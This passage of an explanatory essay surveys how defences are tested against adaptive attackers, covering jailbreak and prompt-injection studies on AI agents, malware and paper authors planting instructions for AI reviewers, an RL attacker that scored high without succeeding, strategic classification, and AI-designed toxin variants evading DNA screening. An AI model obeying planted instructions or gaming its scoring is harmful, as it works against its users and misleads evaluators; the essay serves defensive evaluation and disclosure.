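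Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one. Most of these defences added no robustness.

The designers of the 13 defences had often tested them with attacks that broke earlier defences, without adapting those attacks to the new ones. Tramèr and colleagues used attacks that were consistently simpler than the designers' and needed only well-known tools. But no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, so they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning by someone who understands the defence.

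### Twelve defences for language models

Language models face two related kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, users try to get a model to produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a calendar entry, to make it act against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) found that most designers of defences against these attacks had gone back to testing with static test sets or with standard attacks that used little computing power. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 such defences and broke all of them, at least substantially.

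| Family | How it works | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markings that remind the model of its real task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Uses a separate detector to screen text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON |

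Nasr and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of access: white-box access, access to a model's outputs and probabilities, and access to its outputs alone. All their attacks repeat the same loop of proposing text, scoring the results and basing new proposals on the best attempts. One version follows gradients, and another uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes attacks. In a third, which they call search, a language model revises earlier attempts after seeing how the target responded. In the fourth, people write the attacks, and more than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

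The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The researchers tested most of the other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, travel bookings and similar tasks. The next table shows the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the median covers only scenarios in which it succeeded.

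| Defence | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success of search | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
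| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching raised the attacker's median number of queries only from 13 to 14. PIGuard helped more, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half.

In the paper's most striking comparison for the two prompting defences, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training, so it is not due to Spotlighting alone. Results also depended on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised these figures, but they did not test this.

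The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while search succeeded 75% of the time. The designer of a useless defence could therefore have tested it against the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero.

The MELON defence is easier to beat when the attacker knows how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, it was probably following instructions planted in the data. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the model, search attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about this check, and 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the code. Most of these attacks would therefore have succeeded even if MELON's design had been secret.

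People did even better than search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The contestants did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. The comparison favours the contestants in one respect, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

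The contest also shows that a defence can fail and still make manipulation harder. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended version of Gemini, compared with 0.4% when MELON protected it. If every submission had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 17 attempts without MELON and about 500 with it to have an 87% chance of success. Among results with a measurable success rate, this was MELON's best relative to the undefended model. With one setting of GPT-5, slightly more submissions succeeded with MELON than without it.

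Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside material. Planted text cannot add a step to a plan that is already fixed, so most of the chosen attacks would have failed. These defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read an email before it knows what to do. But they resist attack by design, so they depend less on recognising malicious sentences. The results for the 12 defences they tested therefore don't show that every possible defence will fail.

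### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker who gets 800 tries might succeed through persistence alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, separated the effect of persistence from that of learning. In three scenarios, an attacking model had up to 15 attempts. It succeeded in 13 of 36 trials when it could see its earlier attempts and the target's responses, and in none of 36 when it could not.

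The full benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or scoring a supplier fairly. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 trials. The defending model started afresh in each round, as it would if an attacker kept opening new chats.

| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
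|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Attack success rates were still rising when the trials ended. A tester who ran only the first round would have rated all three models almost perfectly safe and seen hardly any difference between them. The benchmark's design partly explains the size of the gap, though, because Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios to favour attacks that emerge over several rounds.

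They also used successful attacks as a static test set, replaying 62 successful sequences word for word against all three models. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally worked on, but in only 12% against the other two. A developer who tests one model with attacks collected on another will therefore tend to underestimate how vulnerable the tested model is to an attacker who works on it directly.

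An attacker benefits less from earlier attempts if the defender can see them too. In another three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 57% of trials when the defending model started each round afresh and in 31% when it remembered previous rounds. A tester who lets the model remember may therefore underestimate the risk from attackers who can open a new session for every attempt.

### Defences that survive their designers' attacks

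Some designers report that their defences hold up even against attacks they adapted themselves. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which first turn a written prompt into lists of numbers, including one list for a marker at the end of the text. The filter classifies the prompt using the numbers for that marker, which seem to summarise the whole prompt. In one collection of harmful prompts, 87.22% worked against an unprotected generator and 0.46% worked with the filter in place.

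Qi and colleagues then simulated an attacker with full knowledge of the generator and the filter. Their program used gradients to alter the prompts so as to minimise

(1 − δ) × L₁ + δ × L₂

where L₁ is low when the prompt produces a harmful image, L₂ is low when the prompt passes the filter, and δ sets the balance between the two aims. With δ at 0, the program ignored the filter and the success rate stayed at 0.46%. With δ at 1, it cared only about passing. The share of prompts that passed rose to 7.34%, but only 13.33% of those still produced harmful images, so the attack success rate was 0.98%. The best balance, with δ at 0.5, reached 1.84%.

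This is better evidence than a result on fixed prompts because the simulated attacker knew the defence, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the payload survived. The results also suggest that getting past the filter makes it harder to produce a harmful image, much as some poisons lost their effect when adapted to TraceGuard.

A capable attacker may achieve more than 1.84%. Qi and colleagues optimised prompts with only one gradient-based attack, on one collection of prompts and one version of Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend search, reinforcement learning or human attackers instead. Qi and colleagues also tried adding extra end markers, which had no effect, but this was a simple trick borrowed from attacks on a different kind of model. They used an automatic nudity detector to decide whether images were harmful,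 so any harmful image it missed would have counted as a failed attack.

Designers have reported even lower figures for defences that later failed. Athalye and colleagues describe a detector for altered images. Its developers had adapted an attack to it and found a success rate of 0%, but the attack had failed only because its gradients pointed the wrong way. Without targeting the detector, Athalye and colleagues made images that the classifier would get wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them, almost the same share as for unaltered images.

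An attack's success rate shows that a defence is at least that weak, but a different attack might succeed more often. Designers are well placed to find flaws in their own defence because they know it best, but they have little to gain from continuing to attack it after a low result. The 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined were not a random sample, so their failures don't give the odds that SafeGuider will fail too. Still, because those defences failed, readers should treat the 1.84% result as provisional until people with no stake in SafeGuider have tried to break it.

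### Cheap and crude attackers

Some security researchers object that all this concerns attackers who hardly exist. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, first released in 2022, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. Their evidence includes the 100 phishing pages described earlier, which used cropped and blurred images. They want researchers to base their assumptions about attackers on what an attack would cost. Several of the team worked at companies such as Meta and Norton, which deal with real attacks every day.

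Later research supports parts of this view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a network intruder usually has no access to the intrusion detection system's weights and no good way to query it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to carry out such attacks maliciously. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on image classifiers work less well against commercial cloud services than research papers suggest.

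A static test set is a reasonable way to measure a defence if attackers only repeat known tricks. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attackers. But attackers can adapt even without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best ones. Language models have made this kind of trial and error much easier. Nasr and colleagues' search needed neither gradients nor an expert to revise each attempt, and with Gemini it usually succeeded within a few dozen queries.

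Malware offers evidence of how real attackers respond to a new kind of test. Security companies now use language models to help examine suspicious files, and some malware writers have started to plant text in their files to mislead those models. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a survey for Cisco's security research group Talos, describes 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was a short script with a comment, addressed to AI tools, stating that the file was harmless. The comment has no effect when the script runs, so an attacker can easily add it without changing the payload.

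Much of this evidence supports Apruzzese and colleagues. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different actors. A filter that searched for that comment would have caught them all. Even the best techniques in the survey misled the AI analysis in only about 35% of test runs. But the survey shows that attackers noticed a new defence and began to target it, and Fetterman reports that some of the methods have since become more advanced.

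Fetterman adds that such text is always detectable because it has to be readable. This argument is more convincing for malware than for email. A program has little reason to contain a message to an AI analyst, so one is suspicious in itself. The planted instructions in Nasr and colleagues' experiments were readable too, but many looked like ordinary office notes, and the detectors let them through.

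Some academics have tried a similar trick. In 2025, journalists found papers online whose authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers, for example in white text on a white background, asking for a favourable review. This too was easy and crude, and anyone who selected the text could see it. The authors also had little chance to practise, since a journal or conference may take months to reply and doesn't usually reveal whether a reviewer used AI.

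In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a model decides whether to accept a paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. In one set of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly accepted the paper in 26 of 60 cases, GPT-5.4 in one and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. In one case, the reply falsely claimed that a reviewer had raised the paper's score, and Gemini treated the claim as true. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a paragraph telling the model to trust the original material over later additions, and successful attacks across the three models fell from 13 of 45 to none. With only 45 trials, a true success rate of about 6% would also be compatible with that result. An attacker who could practise on the same model might do much better.

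Field evidence is also biased towards crude attacks, because investigators can count only the attacks they find. Talos collects this malware by searching for text addressed to AI, so its survey would miss an attacker who fooled the AI in some other way. The lack of known attackers who compute gradients is reasonable evidence that few criminals do so, but weaker evidence that nobody does.

Even a small number of adaptive attackers can account for most successful attacks. Suppose 95% of attackers copy known attacks and a filter stops 99% of these, while the other 5% adapt and succeed 90% of the time. Of every 10,000 attacks, the copiers succeed with 95 and the adaptive attackers with 450. The copiers may also start using the newer attacks. The scripts that Talos found show how quickly a trick can spread once someone has published or shared it, even to crude attackers who could never have devised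 it.

### What a convincing evaluation contains

Testers have to state which attacker the defence is supposed to stop, including what the attacker knows, which answers they can see and how many attempts they get. Athalye and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker at least knows the model's design and training method and can query it. They also object to artificial limits on computing power, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Apruzzese and colleagues' concern about costs still applies. A tester can address both concerns by giving the attacker a generous budget and reporting success at several points within it, as Jain and colleagues did with rounds.

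Testers must design the attack after the defence is finished. If the designers change the defence in response, they need a new attack, because the old one no longer tests what they plan to release. Testers should try several methods, including manual attacks, and examine any attack that fails unexpectedly. For example, an image attack is faulty if it fails even with no limit on how much it may change the picture.

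Testers also have to combine results from several attacks correctly. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 50%, which a designer might report as the worst case, but an attacker who uses whichever attack works on each image reduces accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend finding the most successful attack on each input before averaging across inputs.

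Someone has to check that attacks scored as successful really worked. Nasr and colleagues checked theirs by hand, because their reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes earned a high score without achieving its goal. Automatic judges can also miss attacks that did work, which makes a defence look better than it is.

The evaluation must also report how much the defence worsens results for honest users, and how often the same attacks succeed without it. Carlini and Wagner suggest giving the share of attacks detected at a false positive rate of 1%, and testing on more than one data set. They also ask designers to release their code so that others can attack the defence. The designers of seven of the ten defences they studied had not done so.

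Nasr and colleagues' figures for PIGuard come close to this standard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, an attacker who could see the detector's verdicts and confidence scores and make up to 800 queries succeeded in 71% of scenarios, compared with 100% without the defence. With PIGuard, the median successful attack took 46 queries instead of 13, and the agent completed 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%. A company could use these figures to decide whether the protection was worth the drop in completed tasks. It could not decide that from the fixed attack's 0% success rate.

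## How much of a test to publish

If an email provider released its filter's code for researchers to attack, as Carlini and Wagner recommend, spammers could practise on it too. But a tester has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can announce what it looks for without giving the thresholds, show the details only to people it has vetted, or wait to publish until it has fixed the faults that a release would expose.

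### Arguments for openness

Outsiders often find faults that a test's own designers have missed, as the BenchJack researchers did in AI benchmarks with public scoring programs. But they can sometimes do this without a public release. The researchers who exposed a serious gap in DNA screening, described below, worked privately with the companies concerned. A published fault helps the tester only if the tester can repair it before adversaries use it, and some of the benchmarks' faults proved hard to repair.

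Secrecy can fail without the tester noticing. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues quote a warning from Hardt and colleagues that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because information about a rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from decisions. In Germany, a campaign gathered data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. The African phone lender in the earlier example presumably learned that someone had worked out its rule only after losing the money. This is a reason not to depend on secrecy, but secrecy can still give the tester time to prepare a replacement while adversaries work out the current rule.

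People may also have a right to know the rules that decide their cases. A rejected loan applicant, for example, needs to know the reason in order to correct a mistake in the records. Although a malware writer has no such claim, most filters judge honest people and adversaries alike. For the pharmacist whose note about pills the filter blocked, an explanation of that decision and a person to appeal to would be enough, without the provider's whole word list. But explanations also give adversaries feedback, and a provider that names the words behind every blocked message will gradually reveal its list to anyone who sends enough messages.

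### Why a filter is not like a cipher

A leaked filter is harder to replace than a leaked cipher key. The company can retrain the filter, but attacks often transfer between models trained on similar examples, so many inputs prepared for the old filter will still pass the new one. This is the main argument against applying Kerckhoffs's principle to filters.

The argument is correct, but it supports secrecy less than it may seem to. If a leak does lasting damage, the tester has good reason to guard the filter, and equally good reason to avoid a defence that fails once the filter leaks. Some tests do have a secret that is easy to replace. For example, a company that puts hidden marks in its AI-made pictures can change the key that produces them.

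Few researchers have measured how much secrecy helps. In the Kenyan experiment, disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23%. Secrecy also helped MELON, which uses a hidden check to defend AI agents, but most search attacks on it succeeded despite the secrecy.

### When hiding a rule backfires

A tester can even do worse by hiding its rule. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

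err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The tester's rule is f, and people believe it to be f̂. The share of wrong verdicts is err(f, f̂) when people respond to their belief, and err(f, f) when they know the rule. If err(f, f̂) − err(f, f) is positive, the tester makes more mistakes by keeping the rule secret.

The exam board from earlier shows how this can happen. It set a public pass mark of 12 so that, after faking up to two points, only candidates with a true score of at least 10 would pass. Suppose the board hides the mark and candidates believe it is 11.9. A candidate with a true score of 10.5 fakes 1.4 points, reaches 11.9 and fails. A candidate with 11.95 sees no need to cheat and also fails. Everyone between 10 and 12 fails, although they all deserved to pass and their guess was off by only 0.1. If they had believed the mark was 12.1, only those between 10 and 10.1 would have given up and failed,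 while the others would have faked slightly more points than they needed.

In this model, keeping the rule secret can make people fail who would otherwise pass, but it can't help anyone pass who would otherwise fail. Anyone who passes after guessing the rule wrong has found an input within their reach that the rule accepts, and they could have found the same input if they had known the rule. The "price of opacity" is therefore the share of people who fail because of the secrecy and deserved to pass, minus the share who fail because of it and didn't deserve to pass.

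Suppose the published rule gives 3% of people the wrong verdict, and hiding it changes the verdict for 10%. At most 3% can be undeserving people who would otherwise have passed, since each of those passes was an error. At least 7% are deserving people who now fail, so the tester's error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points. In general, Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule makes the tester worse off whenever the share of people whose verdict changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

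Researchers simulated a lender using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending website. Applicants could change six details, including the amount they asked for and their available credit. If the lender hid its approval rule, they had to infer it from other people's results. Hiding the rule raised the lender's error by about 9 percentage points when each applicant saw few results, and still by about 4 points when each saw 4,096.

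Applicants with unrepresentative contacts suffered most. Prosper's data include a social network, so the researchers could work out whose results each applicant might have seen. One applicant would have got a loan with her true details, but because the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, she drew the wrong conclusion, changed her details and lost the loan. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes similar work on scoring rules, in which groups that see different examples of past scores get unfairly different results.

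These findings compare the same rule when it is hidden and when it is public. The rule came from Hardt and colleagues' method, which sets a higher bar because it assumes people know where the bar is. A lender that planned to keep its rule secret could set a lower one. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which the price of opacity was negative.

How much of a test to publish depends largely on who has to adapt to pass it. If many deserving loan applicants have to adapt, a secret rule will mislead them along with the other applicants. But few people other than malware writers alter a program to get it past an antivirus filter, so the tester benefits when secrecy makes those attempts fail.

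### Filters that choose at random

A tester can publish its rules and still leave the adversary unsure which one will apply by choosing among them at random. Suppose an email provider has two word lists for filtering spam. List A blocks 0.2% of legitimate messages and list B blocks 0.6%. A spammer can disguise an advertisement to get past either list, but disguising it to get past both would ruin the sales pitch. The spammer knows both lists and how often the provider uses each, but not which one it will apply to a given message.

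| What the provider does | Spam delivered | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses list A | 100% | 0.2% |
| Uses A for 75% of messages and B for 25% | 75% | 0.3% |
| Uses each list for half of the messages | 50% | 0.4% |
| Applies both lists to every message | 0% | up to 0.8% |

In the second row, the spammer prepares every advertisement for list A, and the provider catches the quarter it happens to check against B. If the provider used B for more than half of the messages, the spammer would prepare for B instead, so more spam would get through, and the provider would also block more legitimate mail. Applying both lists stops all the spam but could block 8,000 of every million legitimate messages instead of 4,000. Choosing a list at random suits a provider that can't accept that many false positives.

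The provider can publish everything about a randomised filter except the random draw, just as a cipher's design can be public if its key stays secret. A spammer who learns one draw learns nothing about the next. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) found that in its version of the game, the best strategies for both sides have to be random, in line with Dritsoula and colleagues' earlier result for the defender. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) suggests that random strategies may also hold up better when the other side does not behave as the model assumes. Random choice can also make a filter harder to copy. According to Kumar and Mehta, Vorobeychik and Li showed that an adversary's success at reverse engineering depends on how the defender randomises.

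Random choice works badly if the adversary can try again. If the provider picks a list at random for each message and half of the spam gets through, a spammer who sends four copies of an advertisement has a 94% chance that at least one arrives. The provider could apply the same list to near-identical messages, but the spammer could then find out which list it was. The method also fails if one disguise works against every rule in the mix, as Athalye and colleagues' altered pictures did against a randomised image classifier.

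*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) uses a method from cryptography to measure how much secrecy adds to a randomized defence. It defines a game in which the attacker receives a description of the classifier and may submit a limited number of altered samples, with a limit on the size of the changes. Researchers can vary the description from nothing to the complete code and compare the results.

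Honest people may object to random verdicts even when the randomness helps the tester. A filter can block one of two identical emails and deliver the other purely by chance. This may be tolerable for newsletters, but it would be hard to defend in an exam or a loan decision, where people expect the same rule to apply to everyone.

### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous, such as a toxin gene. Most of this software compares the order with known dangerous sequences. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft asked whether AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. They began with ricin. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that virtually all the rewritten sequences passed screening at four DNA companies.

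Horvitz and Wittmann described this early work in a technical report, which Horvitz's website dates to 27 October 2023. At a workshop, Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute the paper. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, a larger team then worked discreetly for ten months with companies and other groups, adapting methods that computer-security teams use in emergencies. The team distributed a patch to DNA companies worldwide before it published anything. It published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

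Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the full study used roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. The software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One program caught only about 23% of the variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

eWeek reports an average detection rate of 72% for the patched software, while the team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports 97%. The preprint's figure covers only variants that a computer analysis judged more likely to keep their function, and eWeek's apparently covers all of them. The 97% figure is more useful because missing a toxin that no longer works does little harm, but it still means that about 3% of the more worrying variants passed.

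The study took place entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company whose staff took part in the study, told reporters that the number of people who had tried to produce malicious proteins was "close to zero".

The team gave DNA companies a patch before the public could read about the gap. The patch could not offer complete protection, because some variants still passed and a company could have ignored the patch. The team also kept its sensitive data out of the published paper. Researchers who want the data have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva.

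A critic without access cannot recalculate the detection rates or check how the team decided which variants were likely to work. This matters because several team members worked for companies whose software or orders the results could affect. IBBIS is separate from Microsoft and the DNA companies, but it isn't fully independent of the study, because Tessa Alexanian, one of the study's authors, worked there.

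### DNA screening since the patches

An adversary might order a gene in pieces and assemble it later. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the patched software could still recognise the pieces. The team cut 5,505 sequences, most of them AI-made variants, into about 700,000 fragments, and prepared about 170,000 harmless fragments for comparison. Without further changes, two of the four programs did about as well on fragments as on whole sequences, except for the shortest fragments. The third missed many dangerous fragments, and the fourth wrongly flagged many harmless ones. Newer versions of both did better.

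The test left out the variants that were hardest to detect. Wittmann and colleagues included an AI-made variant only if at least three of the four programs had already flagged it as a whole sequence. The results therefore show how well the software recognises pieces of variants it could already detect whole, and give little information about the variants it had previously missed.

In a more reassuring laboratory study with harmless proteins, Wittmann and colleagues report that the design tools they tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past the patched software. A successful attack needs both, and the two seem to conflict here because today's design tools are limited. Wittmann and colleagues expect screening by similarity to become less effective as those tools improve. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* makes the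 same forecast.

In November 2026, Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security, gave a more urgent warning in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software, initially for toxins, that would predict what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known threats. Such a filter would measure something much closer to what an adversary needs to preserve. Wittmann and colleagues write that nobody has such a system ready for use.

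Sentinel Bio also wants to keep secret which companies screen their orders. It set out this policy of "strategic ambiguity" in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay published by the US think tank IFP. A public list of companies that screen would bring them customers, but it would also show criminals which companies to avoid.

The essay compares ambiguity about which companies screen DNA orders with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars were equipped. The comparison makes ambiguity look more powerful than it probably is for DNA, where it can strengthen broad screening but can't replace it. A car thief steals repeatedly, so even a small risk per car adds up, and one tracked car can lead police to a whole gang. Someone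 who wants a dangerous gene may need only one successful order. In the essay's own model, screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only once 50% to 60% of companies screen.

Withholding details also makes the evidence harder to check. A 2025 study suggested that many companies had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, but other researchers disputed its methods. According to the essay, several unpublished studies support the overall conclusion. That may well be true, but readers have to take it on trust.

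The US government has since moved towards official testing. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also simulate attacks on the software and the suppliers. The policy does not cover private buyers, and NIST's work depends on funding.

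Certification reduces criminals' uncertainty about which suppliers screen their orders, because researchers have to know which suppliers they may use. The reduction may be small, since a supplier without a certificate may still screen its orders, and a criminal can't safely assume that it doesn't.

### Public detectors for AI-made content

Some lawmakers want people to have a test they can run themselves. California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and offer a free public tool that checks whether a file came from their system. The Act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026.

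The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-made content, including text, in a form that machines can detect. The requirement applies from August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies that sign the code would provide a free detector or a similar service for checking their own content.

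These tools look for a company's own mark, while detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero check whether a text resembles AI writing. A tool that looks for a mark should rarely flag a picture that a person made by hand. But a negative result means little, because the picture may come from another company's system or one that adds no marks, or someone may have removed the mark.

A free detector helps people who want to remove a mark, because they can use it to check whether they have succeeded. It could also help someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph by adding a false mark. California lets companies restrict access in response to demonstrable security risks, so they can limit queries from users who seem to be probing the tool. They can't make the limits very strict, though, because a journalist checking hundreds of pictures may look much like someone trying to remove a mark.

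A public detection tool probably helps evaders only modestly, and mainly those who depend on a particular company's product, since anyone determined to avoid a mark can use a system that doesn't add one. Most people caught by a mark never try to remove it, and the public can make little use of a mark without a way to read it. The laws also let a company answer queries on its own computers without publishing the detector's code or the key behind the mark. If someone extracts the key, the company can use a new one for new content, although older content will still carry the old mark.

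Hidden marks could also help with DNA orders. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, an early version of a Google DeepMind system that marks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. Adversaries usually want to remove marks from pictures, but if a DNA company treated a mark as a sign that an order was safe, they would want to forge one. A public detector would help them check their forgeries, so access to it would need more care.

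### Five ways to release a test

The options below differ in what they withhold from adversaries and from honest critics, who want to know whether the test works and treats people fairly.

| Option | What an adversary lacks | What an honest critic lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Only secrets that change, such as a random draw or unused questions | Nothing |
| Delayed release | The chance to exploit a fault before the repair | The chance to check the test or warn others during the delay |
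| Vetted access | The details, unless someone leaks them | The details, if the application fails, and often the freedom to publish them |
| Principles without thresholds or items | The point at which an altered input will pass | A way to check that the test follows its principles |
| Private testing by an outside body | The details, and perhaps the names of the weakest testers | The raw results, and perhaps the methods |

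Publishing a test in full works best when its inputs are hard to change or when the test was designed for people who know its rules. Full publication also suits tests that many honest people must adapt to, as in Ghalme and colleagues' loan example. It is most dangerous for a filter that relies on features an adversary can easily change, though such a filter is weak even when kept secret.

Delaying publication makes sense only if the tester can use the time to repair something. The Paraphrase team had a patch to distribute, and by October 2025 about two years had passed since the first technical report. During that time, customers and other researchers could not judge how well DNA companies screened their orders. Without a repair or an end date, a delay is just secrecy, and the tester has little reason to end it.

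Vetted access becomes riskier as more people receive it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking the details in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. A smaller group is safer but may miss more faults. The tester may be tempted to exclude its harshest critics, which is a good reason to let another organisation decide who gets access, as the Paraphrase team did with IBBIS.

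Publishing only a test's principles protects it if adversaries lose something by changing an input more than necessary. A spammer who doesn't know a filter's threshold, for example, may have to delete more of the sales pitch than the filter requires. This approach gives Wikipedia's editors little protection, since adversaries lose almost nothing by removing stylistic signs of AI writing. A vague rule also leaves honest people uncertain, which makes it a poor choice for exams and loans, where people need to know what to aim for, and a better one for malware filters, which honest programmers can usually ignore.

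An outside body can measure a test's performance without publishing the test. NIST has run a monthly exercise for DNA companies since August 2025. Each month, companies can obtain 1,000 sequences and decide which ones to flag. Only 400 count towards their scores, 200 dangerous and 200 harmless. IBBIS and two other organisations distribute the sequences, and NIST receives the results without the companies' names. Anonymity protects companies from embarrassment and hides the weakest ones from criminals, but it also means customers can't use the results to choose a supplier.

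Such an exercise shows whether software can do its basic job. Its test set is static, so a good score is weak evidence of how the software would perform against an adversary who adapts. The simulated attacks that NIST is due to carry out under the new US policy could provide better evidence. NIST could then publish the false positive rate, what the attackers knew, how many attempts they made and how often they succeeded, but keep the successful sequences secret.
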